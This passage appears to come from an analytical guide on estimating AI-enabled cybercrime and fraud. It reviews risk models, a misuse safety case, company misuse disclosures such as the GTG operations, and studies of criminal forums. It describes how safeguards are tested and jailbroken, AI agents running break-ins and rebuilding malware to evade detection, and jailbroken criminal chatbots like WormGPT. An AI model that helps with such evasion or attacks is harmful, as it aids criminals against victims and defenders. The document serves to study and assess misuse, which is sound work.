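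The estimate of how many such gangs exist starts from about 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. Murray and colleagues assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 80 of those went after companies of the right size, that 32 both locked and stole the data, and that about ten got in through a software flaw. Their plausible range is one to 40. The chance of success comes from multiplying the chances at each step, such as 60% for getting in and 50% for running the malicious code, which leaves 6.4% for the whole attack. With damage of about $0.8 million per success, the result is

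10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This is the baseline without useful AI. Only about a fifth of the damage is ransom, and the rest is the victim's recovery cost, which the gang doesn't receive. Murray and colleagues calculate the attackers' income only to check that the other numbers are plausible. Each gang collects $2.1 million a year, or roughly $150,000 per member after costs, compared with an assumed salary of $30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia. (Rodriguez and colleagues valued the same kind of labour at nearly 17 times as much.)

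Experts estimate directly how many gangs there will be and how often they will attack, so the attacker in this model doesn't maximise profit or choose anything. The estimates also don't have to be consistent with what the gangs earn. One of the figures behind the 200 attempts was based on the assumption that a gang needs about 12 paid ransoms a year to stay motivated. But 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate, and 30% of victims paying, produce fewer than four. An analyst could check this kind of model by putting its numbers into the profit calculation to see whether the gangs would carry on.

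To account for AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, so for the other eight scenarios they had a language model play five different experts. When human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, the humans expected a much larger increase in losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, some specialists worry that nobody has validated simulated experts for this purpose, but many want to test them because suitable people are scarce and expensive.

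With the AI available in October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' estimates reflected the possibility that AI tools could mislead or slow down such attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline, which artificially lowered the averages. Their estimates for ransomware against smaller companies run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

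Murray and colleagues' model only partly accounts for what stops an attacker. A target's defences can defeat the attacker at any step, but the model leaves out any improvements defenders make in response to AI. It also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, as if safeguards didn't exist. Murray and colleagues made this assumption because determined attackers could get past most safeguards at the time, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

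### Attackers who run out of patience

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one, focused mainly on safeguards, for an imaginary AI company whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. It assumes an attacker who is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

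What stops this attacker is mostly delay. The expected annual damage is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards leave a, D and f(t) unchanged. They only make each step take longer, so the attacker needs more time to reach the same chance of success.

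In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack. Five give up after 30 days and five after 60. Their chances of success are 2% and 6% respectively without the assistant, and 10% and 20% with an unprotected assistant, so the expected number of successes rises from 0.4 to 1.5 a year. If safeguards double the time that everything takes, the 60-day group gets only as far as it would have in 30 days with the unprotected assistant (10%), and the 30-day group only as far as in 15 days (say 4%). The expected number of successes is then 0.7 a year, so the protected assistant adds 0.3 a year instead of 1.1.

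To measure the delay, the company pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. When a tester does something that would normally lead to a ban, the company lets them continue and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The company also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls to a level that a novice might pay.

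The testing continues after release, and the company has one month to respond if the estimated risk is heading for its limit. In a simulation where all the safeguards suddenly failed, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers needed time to use their new access. Clymer and colleagues chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, and they accept that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days to cause.

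Of these assessments, only this one calculates how attackers respond to a safeguard, and the only response it allows is running out of time. It fixes the number of attempts, so it leaves out any change in how many people try because of bans or an easily misused assistant. It also assumes that attackers keep sending the same requests in the same order, and it doesn't account for anyone who switches to an open-weight model halfway through. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a company can choose cautious values. The results depend heavily on the distribution f(t), which comes from surveying experts. If all ten people in the example were willing to continue for 120 days, doubling the time would still leave each of them with at least the 20% chance that an unprotected assistant gave after 60 days.

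### Thresholds for novices and experts

AI companies also publish frameworks that set out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each based on a different assumed attacker.

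A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use existing types of weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The attacker in this case is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace an expert whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred people in the world.

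For "otherwise," Anthropic suggests comparing with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A new model could therefore cross the threshold even if a competitor's model already offered the same help and the new model's marginal uplift was close to zero. This baseline makes sense for an industry-wide rule, since it prevents each company from excusing its own model by pointing to the others. It is less useful for estimating how much harm one company's safeguards would prevent.

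Neither threshold specifies how likely an attack is or how many people would attempt one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection applies here, but the best reply is that a company has to set its threshold before the misuse appears, and for a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 it can't wait to see how attackers behave. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues add that uplift trials can only measure existing systems, whereas benchmark scores can support estimates about future ones.

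Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a related reply, that broad testing is a valuable early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. They agree that their framework is incomplete, but argue that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. That is reasonable for fraud and ordinary hacking, where a company can watch what criminals do and correct its estimates. For rare catastrophes, the company has to rely on what a model can do instead of what attackers have done, at least for now. It still has to choose which attacker to plan for, since the same model may greatly help a graduate and be useless to a funded team.

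The table sets these attackers side by side.

| Assessment | Who | Skill | Money and time | Alternatives | Stopped by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability test | Nobody specified | Not stated | Only the test's limits | None | Failing the task |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Someone repeating a famous attack | Median Google security specialist | Labour at $500,000 a year, plus expenses | The same attack without AI | Expensive stages |
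| Murray and colleagues (ransomware example) | About ten gangs of ten people | Experienced professionals (OC3) | About $100,000 a month; 200 attempts a year | The same attack without useful AI | The victim's defences, but no AI safeguards |
| Clymer and colleagues | A lone novice | Little or none | Under $30,000; over two weeks | The same attempt without the assistant | Running out of time |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | Individuals or groups | Basic, such as a science degree | Not stated | Not stated | Classifiers, access controls and monitoring |
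| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Recent PhDs from leading universities | Millions of dollars; time not stated | Recruiting a rare specialist, with 2023's AI | Lack of expertise, and stronger safeguards |

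## Read AI companies' misuse disclosures

Risk assessments make assumptions about attackers, but AI companies know a good deal about real ones. When a company investigates an account, its staff can often read what the user asked for and why, which victims and police rarely can. Companies' misuse disclosures are therefore the most direct evidence of how attackers use AI.

### From detection to publication

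An investigation starts when an automated safeguard flags an account or investigators follow up a lead. OpenAI began looking into one Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Investigators then examine the activity, look for linked accounts, ban them, and often pass details to other companies or the authorities. The AI company chooses which cases to publish.

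Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company had banned and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A count like that depends on how much misuse there is, how many investigators a company has, and what it considers worth reporting.

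Detection and publication both create selection effects, meaning that the cases we see differ systematically from those we don't. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model, and 50 of them belong to ambitious operations. If the company catches half of those 50 and a tenth of the rest, ambitious operations make up 21% of the accounts it catches, though only 5% of the total. If it then publishes its ten most striking cases, all ten may be ambitious operations.

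Detection can also bias the disclosures the other way, because careless people are easier to catch. In a discussion of biological research, Anthropic says that open malicious intent often suggests an unsophisticated user. One of the data thieves in its September report exposed his own server's address and registered a web domain that imitated the French police. A more careful thief who asked only for ordinary-looking code might never appear in such a report.

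An AI company has little information about money or results, even for the attackers it catches. OpenAI says it can't independently verify what attackers do outside its platform. If a company bans an account before an extortion victim has replied, it may never learn whether the victim paid. These gaps make it hard to calculate either a profit or a failure rate.

Disclosures also don't give the total number of users, attackers or attempts with which to compare the reported cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. It published neither number, and scammers' use is especially hard to count because a scammer's request to translate a message can look like anyone else's.

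### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Aggregate data are less distorted than selected cases because they include unremarkable ones. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify what the users had done. Guru and colleagues extracted individual actions from a summary of each account's activity and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

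Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 69% used AI to develop capabilities, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on AI less once they are inside. But only attackers who got into a network could move through it, and the study doesn't report how many of the 832 did. If one in ten got in, the 54 would be about two-thirds of them.

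Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds three parts: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm he wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim can still score highly, and Guru and colleagues chose this method to catch such people early. They say the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed, so it can't serve as a probability of success in a model like Murray and colleagues'.

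The share of banned accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The odds that a banned account was medium risk or higher rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, compared with the low-risk ones, to produce that rise. That is a big change for six months, but not impossible for a company that was working on improving its detection.

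Other figures from the study suggest a more gradual change. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more frequent and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent, while the development of capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit the claim that attackers were starting to use AI in live operations, though only a minority did so.

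Attackers' technical skill had only a weak correlation with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI helps unskilled people become dangerous. But the correlation could also be weak because part of the score depends on how much the model contributed, and a skilled attacker may need less help. Such an attacker could get a modest score and still do more damage than a novice who asked the model for everything.

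The telecommunications company Verizon analysed an earlier version of the same data for its annual study of security breaches. The blog post *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that the sample covered 793 attackers from March 2025 to February 2026, fewer than 1% of whom were rated as high or critical risk. The two samples overlap almost completely, so nearly all of the accounts in Anthropic's "medium risk or higher" category must have been medium risk. The increase from 33% to 56% was mostly a move from low to medium risk, with no sign of a surge in the most dangerous attackers.

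Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median attacker researched or used AI help for 15 documented techniques, and that some did so for 40 or 50. The median observation of AI-assisted malware involved a technique that already had 55 known malware examples, and less than 2.5% involved techniques with one known example or none. Verizon concluded, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), that "AI's primary impact is currently operational", with attackers automating and scaling up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

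This is good evidence that attackers mostly do familiar things with AI, but weaker evidence that they do nothing new, because the researchers could only sort actions into ATT&CK, a catalogue of known techniques. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself. Their example is GTG-1002, an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 (GTG is the company's prefix for groups that misuse AI). The operation received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It differed because its AI agent linked the techniques together and carried them out.

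### Break-ins and AI-built exploits

The September report describes several operations in which AI agents did this kind of work. One was run by GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and email from at least two makers of drone components.

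GTG-20006 used AI throughout its operation, and its most economically interesting use was evading detection. When a security product starts detecting a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to pay someone to rebuild it. This group's AI agents checked for detection and rebuilt the malware automatically. Anthropic says this shifts the cost back to defenders, since capable attackers can, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. Anthropic doesn't report how much labour the group saved or how often the rebuilt tools worked.

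GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and other credentials that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, an affiliate started with one stolen token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

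Those speeds are impressive, but ShinyHunters was already known for several large data thefts. To find the marginal uplift from AI agents, we would need to know how long similar break-ins took the same people before they had them. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is the company's estimate, not a measured comparison.

According to Anthropic, a shortage of working exploits and of people who can use them has traditionally limited hackers. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, used AI to tackle both shortages. Its AI agents searched for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, and one line of research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in a month. The group targeted around 50 organisations and broke into an education-technology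 company and a retailer.

The word "possible" matters because about two-thirds of the problems a model reported in Carlini and colleagues' test of Chrome extensions were false alarms. The September report says that GTG-10007 confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product, but it doesn't say how many of the dozen or more possible flaws were real.

The case is also less clear evidence about amateurs than it first appears. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the work to two Chinese undergraduates, whereas Anthropic says two of the operators were undergraduates. It adds that one of them had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. He sounds more like an early-career professional than a novice whom AI had turned into a hacker.

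An AI-built exploit still has to reach victims before anyone makes money from it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computer systems. GTIG believed AI had helped develop the exploit, the first such case it had found. Google warned the tool's maker and says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. If so, the criminals paid the fixed cost of the exploit and earned nothing from it.

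The exploit was also limited to bypassing the second step of a login, so the criminals still needed a valid username and password for every victim. Cheaper exploits would not have helped them much if they were short of passwords.

Google didn't think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it had no conversations to read. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Tidying up the code before using it would have removed much of this evidence. Investigators therefore recognise only a minimum number of AI-built exploits, and that number could fall as criminals become more careful, even if the real number is rising.

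### Dating apps and scam compounds

The largest fraud in Anthropic's September report involved more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China that Anthropic calls GTG-15001. The studio claimed that all the apps' users were human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. At one message a minute, human staff would have needed almost 40,000 hours to write them, or two weeks of full-time work for about 490 people.

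The studio still hired people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which the fake personas couldn't do. This made the personas more believable. The studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow.

OpenAI's cases involve more human labour. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Cambodian network it calls "Date Bait", which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The network bought social media advertisements that led to an AI chatbot acting as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over with help from ChatGPT and pressed the target to pay for a series of invented tasks. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Another operation in the report, "False Witness", targeted fraud victims. The scammers pretended to be lawyers who could recover the lost money, and used ChatGPT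 mostly to translate messages.

The Cambodian network that OpenAI investigated after WhatsApp's tip ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. It also used ChatGPT to advertise jobs for human "chatters", with flights, accommodation, meals and visas included. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and detention and escape attempts came up in some conversations. OpenAI couldn't establish the circumstances of any particular worker, but it says these signs are consistent with reports of forced labour in the region.

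Forced labour complicates any attacker model. The person typing the messages may be trying to pay off a debt or avoid punishment, and may have no say in which scam to run or which tools to use. The boss is the one comparing profits, if anyone is. Raising the typist's risk of arrest would then do little to deter the scam, unless it made workers harder for the boss to find.

The table shows what the disclosures report about the money in these criminal cases. It also includes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked hotel-booking and financial companies before he turned to AI companies.

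| Operation | Reach | Money mentioned | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 (ShinyHunters affiliates) | Thousands of organisations, through their software suppliers | Rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies that one affiliate was also extorting | The attacker's claim |
| GTG-50020 | 26 gigabytes from one victim; later about 30 AI companies in four days | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | The price he asked, not what he received |
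| GTG-15001 (dating apps) | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | None | |
| Date Bait | Hundreds of targets at a time | Thousands of dollars a day | The scammers' own messages |
| False Witness | Not stated | Thousands of dollars from individual victims | The scammers' own messages |
| Cambodian network, July 2026 | Hundreds of targets | Thousands of dollars from individual victims | The scammers' own messages |

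None of these accounts gives the attackers' total costs, so we can't calculate their profits. Even the revenue figures are very loose. If "thousands of dollars a day" means $2,000 to $9,000 and "hundreds of victims a month" means 200 to 900, the average Date Bait victim lost somewhere between about $70 and $1,350. OpenAI says it couldn't verify the numbers, and scam workers may also exaggerate their results to impress their supervisors.

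### How the five predictions fare

The disclosures best fit the prediction that attackers put more effort into more valuable targets. Date Bait aimed its advertisements at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Its daily reports listed the staff assigned to each target and his "kill value", the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him in a final payment. In the October 2025 report, a scam operation probably based in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through advertisements. The ShinyHunters affiliates went after software suppliers, where one break-in could expose hundreds of customers. A profit-seeking attacker should choose targets this way, although we don't know whether Date Bait's staff spent more time on targets with higher kill values.

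The idea that attackers adopt AI where it eases a binding constraint fits the hacking cases fairly well. Skilled labour is expensive, and both the spies and the data thieves gave AI agents large amounts of that work. In fraud, the most common request was for translation, which makes sense for Date Bait, where supervisors spoke Chinese and workers spoke Indonesian. But OpenAI judged that the way scammers reached people, including paid advertisements, mattered more than whether AI had written the text. In the influence campaigns it studied, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. If finding victims is the binding constraint for scammers, better text will bring in little extra money. Settling this would require figures for the same crew's output before and after it adopted AI.

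A rational attacker should also choose the cheapest adequate tool, whether or not it uses AI. The hired callers in the dating apps and the job advertisements for chatters fit this, because the bosses kept paying for people where AI wasn't good enough or people were cheap enough. Verizon's finding about malware is harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious why attackers would ask a model to write new malware when 55 known examples already do the job. Asking may take less time than finding and adapting old code. Security products may also recognise the old code, which would explain why nearly two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study also sought help with disguising files. Either reason would make the choice rational, but an attacker who simply asks AI for everything would leave the same record.

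Rational-attacker models predict that when prices or bans change, attackers switch to the most profitable substitute. The disclosures show that attackers do respond to bans. OpenAI reports that large scam centres usually try to start again with a few changes. After WhatsApp closed one operation's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Other attackers moved to a different model or used stolen access. But the disclosures don't give the cost of these responses, so we can't tell whether attackers chose the most profitable one. Reopening an account, for example, is sensible if it costs $5 and may be foolish if it costs $5,000.

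The evidence on new entrants is the weakest. Guru and colleagues say that more low-skill and medium-skill attackers were using AI in live operations in the second half of their study, and that the number of attackers using AI is growing. But their evidence is the proportion of banned accounts at each risk level, which can rise even when the number of accounts falls. An account's history also doesn't show whether its owner was a criminal before opening it. ShinyHunters affiliates and Cambodian scam compounds are existing businesses, and the students of GTG-10007 may have been headed for hacking careers anyway.

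### Did AI close the gap with state hackers?

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to their existing workflows, and that it had found no evidence that its models gave hackers novel capabilities. Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals.

These conclusions contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI was writing mainly about what attackers can do, and Anthropic about how many people they need to do it. Anthropic agrees that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. It says that AI reduces attackers' costs (c and F in the profit calculation) while leaving the possible payoffs (v) about the same, which makes "previously marginal targets viable".

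That is a prediction of the rational-attacker model, and the published cases don't test it. A test would require Anthropic to show attackers targeting victims who weren't worth the effort before. The victims it describes include an airline, an energy company and government ministries, which were worth attacking long before 2025.

A gap also closes only if the weaker side gains more than the stronger one. The September report describes criminals and a lone political hacker running campaigns that look like a state's, but it also describes a Russian espionage group using AI to automate its own work. If both sides became five times as productive, the ratio between them would stay the same. Anthropic's evidence better supports the narrower claim that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its quality.

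The two companies still differ in emphasis. OpenAI described some hackers as seeking "incremental efficiency", while Anthropic described a collapse. Timing explains part of the difference, because OpenAI's report came out a month before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. By 2026, Anthropic was finding the same way of working among criminals and political hackers, some of whom used agent software that anyone can download. But OpenAI's reports on fraud barely changed between October 2025 and July 2026, with scammers still translating messages, inventing personas and doing office work. If timing were the whole explanation, we would expect more change there too.

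How companies select cases probably explains more. Anthropic's June study and September report cover periods that overlap by about four months. In the June data, 6.5% of accounts used AI for lateral movement, while in most of the cyber operations in the September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Some of that difference reflects the September report's later dates, but much of it must come from choosing the most notable cases. The products differ too. Four in five accounts in the June study used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while OpenAI's October cases mostly involved people asking ChatGPT for text and code.

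Commercial interest is harder to assess, because it can lead a company to downplay or exaggerate misuse. A company wants its product to seem safe, and OpenAI stresses that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". A company may also benefit when its product seems powerful enough to be dangerous, especially if it can say that its best models are well protected. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models and credits their safeguards with greatly limiting harmful use. Google, which sells threat intelligence, opens its May report with the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers and says further down that they mostly use it for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

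These interests seem to affect headlines more than data. Anthropic itself published the figures that most qualify its claim of a collapse, though a company intent on exaggeration could have kept them private. It could also help separate changes over time from differences in how cases were selected by running its current detection methods on any records it still has from early 2025 and counting the results by the same rules. Until somebody does that, the June data are the better guide to what an ordinary banned hacker does with AI, and the September cases to what a capable one can do.

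## Read criminal forums and underground markets

AI companies see only the criminals who use their models. On criminal forums, people also discuss the tools they gave up on and the older methods they still prefer, and they often complain about money. But a post contains only what its author chose to tell strangers, so forums are better evidence of what criminals think of AI than of what they do with it.

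### What 97,895 threads contain

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of these discussions. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it), and found 97,895 threads started since November 2022, the latest from December 2025.

A single matching post brought in its whole thread, so many threads had little to do with AI. The team sorted them with a topic model, software that groups texts with similar language. It found 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and the AI topics never attracted more than 100 threads a month. That figure is probably an underestimate, because the software failed to group 43.7% of the threads on one site's AI boards.

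The team then read about 3,200 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 because those threads seemed to be about vibe coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The sampling method affected which uses of AI appeared. The model picked threads that matched its instructions, and these were longer, more detailed and more obviously about AI. On their own, they would have suggested that criminals used AI mainly for programming. The other two samples contained far more common uses that were missing from the model's selection. The model also labelled 106 threads as cases of someone overcoming a barrier with AI. These would be useful evidence about novices if the labels were right, but the researchers found that such labels were almost always wrong.

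### Where AI took hold

AI caught on mostly in schemes that earn very little per attempt. People used it to fill websites with text that would bring in search traffic and advertising money, to run social media bots, to produce e-books, and to write messages for romance scams. These schemes already relied on templates and automation, and they still took a lot of work. The operators edited the text and posted it gradually so that search engines and social networks wouldn't penalise them.

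AI helped people who could already program, who used it for routine code much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Novices got code they couldn't repair when it broke. For malware and other criminal tools, most people kept using ready-made scripts, which sellers often give away once the scripts become less effective. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account from before 2026 of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and almost no discussion of using AI agents to run attack services or cash out.

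This fits the prediction that attackers choose the cheapest adequate tool. A free script that works is better value than a model whose output an expert has to check. For spam and bots, any plausible text will do, so the model is cheaper.

### More spam for the same money

More output didn't make these people richer. From 2024, owners of spam websites complained of falling income and blamed chatbots and Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors. Many responded by using AI to produce even more pages. Romance scammers said that potential victims had become suspicious of automated messages or were talking to chatbots instead. Some went back to talking personally with fewer people and charging them more.

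People can have a good reason to adopt AI even if it doesn't raise their income. Suppose 100 people each run ten spam websites and share $50,000 a month in advertising money, or $500 each. AI then lets everyone run 50 sites, but advertisers spend no more than before, so the main result is five times as much spam. Each site now earns $10 instead of $50, and each person still makes $500, minus the cost of the AI. Anyone who stayed at ten sites would make only about $100.

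Economists call this saturation. In the profit calculation, N goes up and v goes down, because profits were always limited by the supply of advertising money or, in a romance scam, of people willing to pay, rather than by the effort of writing. Criminals' incomes are therefore a poor measure of harm. If scammers send five times as many messages and earn the same, they waste far more of other people's time and may reach victims they would otherwise have missed.

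### Coding assistants become normal in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. From January, forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming on a large scale, as the software industry was doing. They used it mostly for the ordinary code that any online business needs.

Forum members' incomes didn't rise as they took up AI. People announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work and fewer freelance jobs. In a typical discussion of personal finances, some people supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools.

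A language model picked 548 of the 575 threads in the 2026 sample, and the team's own earlier comparison had shown that this kind of selection exaggerates the importance of programming. The sample is good evidence of what people who programmed with AI said about it, but it can't show how common they were compared with spammers and bot operators.

The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science fiction series, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang, and one person can buy and run the whole package. In "Vibercrime", people gradually adopt coding assistants. Skilled criminals get somewhat faster and more beginners attempt cybercrime with fragile programs, but the business stays much the same. The team found traces of both. Up to mid-2026 the forums looked more like Vibercrime, although the beginners were mostly getting stuck. Spam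 and bot networks came closest to the Stand-Alone Complex, as their owners were already using automation to fight the automated defences of search engines and social networks.

### Doubts on more selective forums

Open forums attract many amateurs, so comparing them with places that vet their members is useful. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Nearly half came from XSS and Exploit.in, two forums with many experienced criminals. The researchers judged that 32% of the conversations showed high technical expertise and 40% showed low expertise.

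These people were curious about AI but skeptical. They discussed misusing mainstream products more often than buying criminal ones, and 17.6% of the conversations focused on concerns. The most common concern was that AI didn't work well enough, especially for malware. Some feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would pass their conversations to the police, or that the seller of a criminal AI tool would use it to steal from them. In the rational-attacker model, the fear of being reported raises the expected punishment, q·L, even if nobody is monitoring the conversations.

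Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", and that it looked more promising for scams than for malware. Two teams reached similar conclusions from very different forums, which is reassuring. But Dupont and colleagues kept only 163 of the 12,707 threads their search returned, and they left out sexual imagery and automated cryptocurrency trading. Their study describes attitudes well but provides little evidence of how many criminals use AI.

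A third study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), compared how much people talk about AI at different stages of a fraud. It counted AI-related terms in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, up to January 2026. The terms appeared in 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments, or 0.3%. Of those 1,102, 62% were in a single community about hacking, and eight were in the communities for attacking bank accounts and laundering money combined.

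Yet posts about laundering drew the most replies, with a median of four comments compared with two or three elsewhere. People evidently wanted help with cashing out, but they hardly mentioned AI when discussing it. We would expect this if AI had made the early steps of fraud easier but had not changed cashing out, the step that limits fraud. However, this evidence is only a count of the words used in posts, and someone who uses ChatGPT to write to a bank has no particular reason to say so.

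### What the criminal chatbots sold

The criminal AI products that got the most press were chatbots such as WormGPT, which appeared in mid-2023. Its seller advertised it as free of ChatGPT's restrictions and able to write malware and phishing emails. According to SOCRadar, a security company, it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021, and the seller claimed to have trained it further on malicious code.

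*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 such services from that year. Only 14 were commercial products. The other 198 were public chatbots set up on two ordinary websites, Poe and FlowGPT. Every underlying model the researchers could identify had been built by someone other than the service's operators, often OpenAI. Some of the products worked, and a few produced malicious code that ran and evaded antivirus programs.

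Buyers of criminal AI services risked paying for a tool that never arrived or later stopped working. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them, and other WormGPT customers reported the same experience. Of the nine services the team tested, only four still worked in March 2024. Three of the other five had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they ran on.

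WormGPT's income was also smaller than the study suggests. The researchers traced 84 payments to its cryptocurrency addresses over about eight weeks and estimated its revenue at $28,325. But the payments they list add up to 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, which were worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's prices. Eighty-four payments at the advertised €109 would also come to about $10,000. Despite worldwide news coverage, WormGPT had fewer than a hundred customers, unless it also took payments at other addresses.

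Experienced criminals were unimpressed by these products. In the conversations Dupont and colleagues studied, some dismissed them as scams or as jailbroken versions of mainstream models. Participants mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. On the forums Hughes and colleagues read, most people who brought up such chatbots wanted free access or were speculating about the future, and few described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work just as well.

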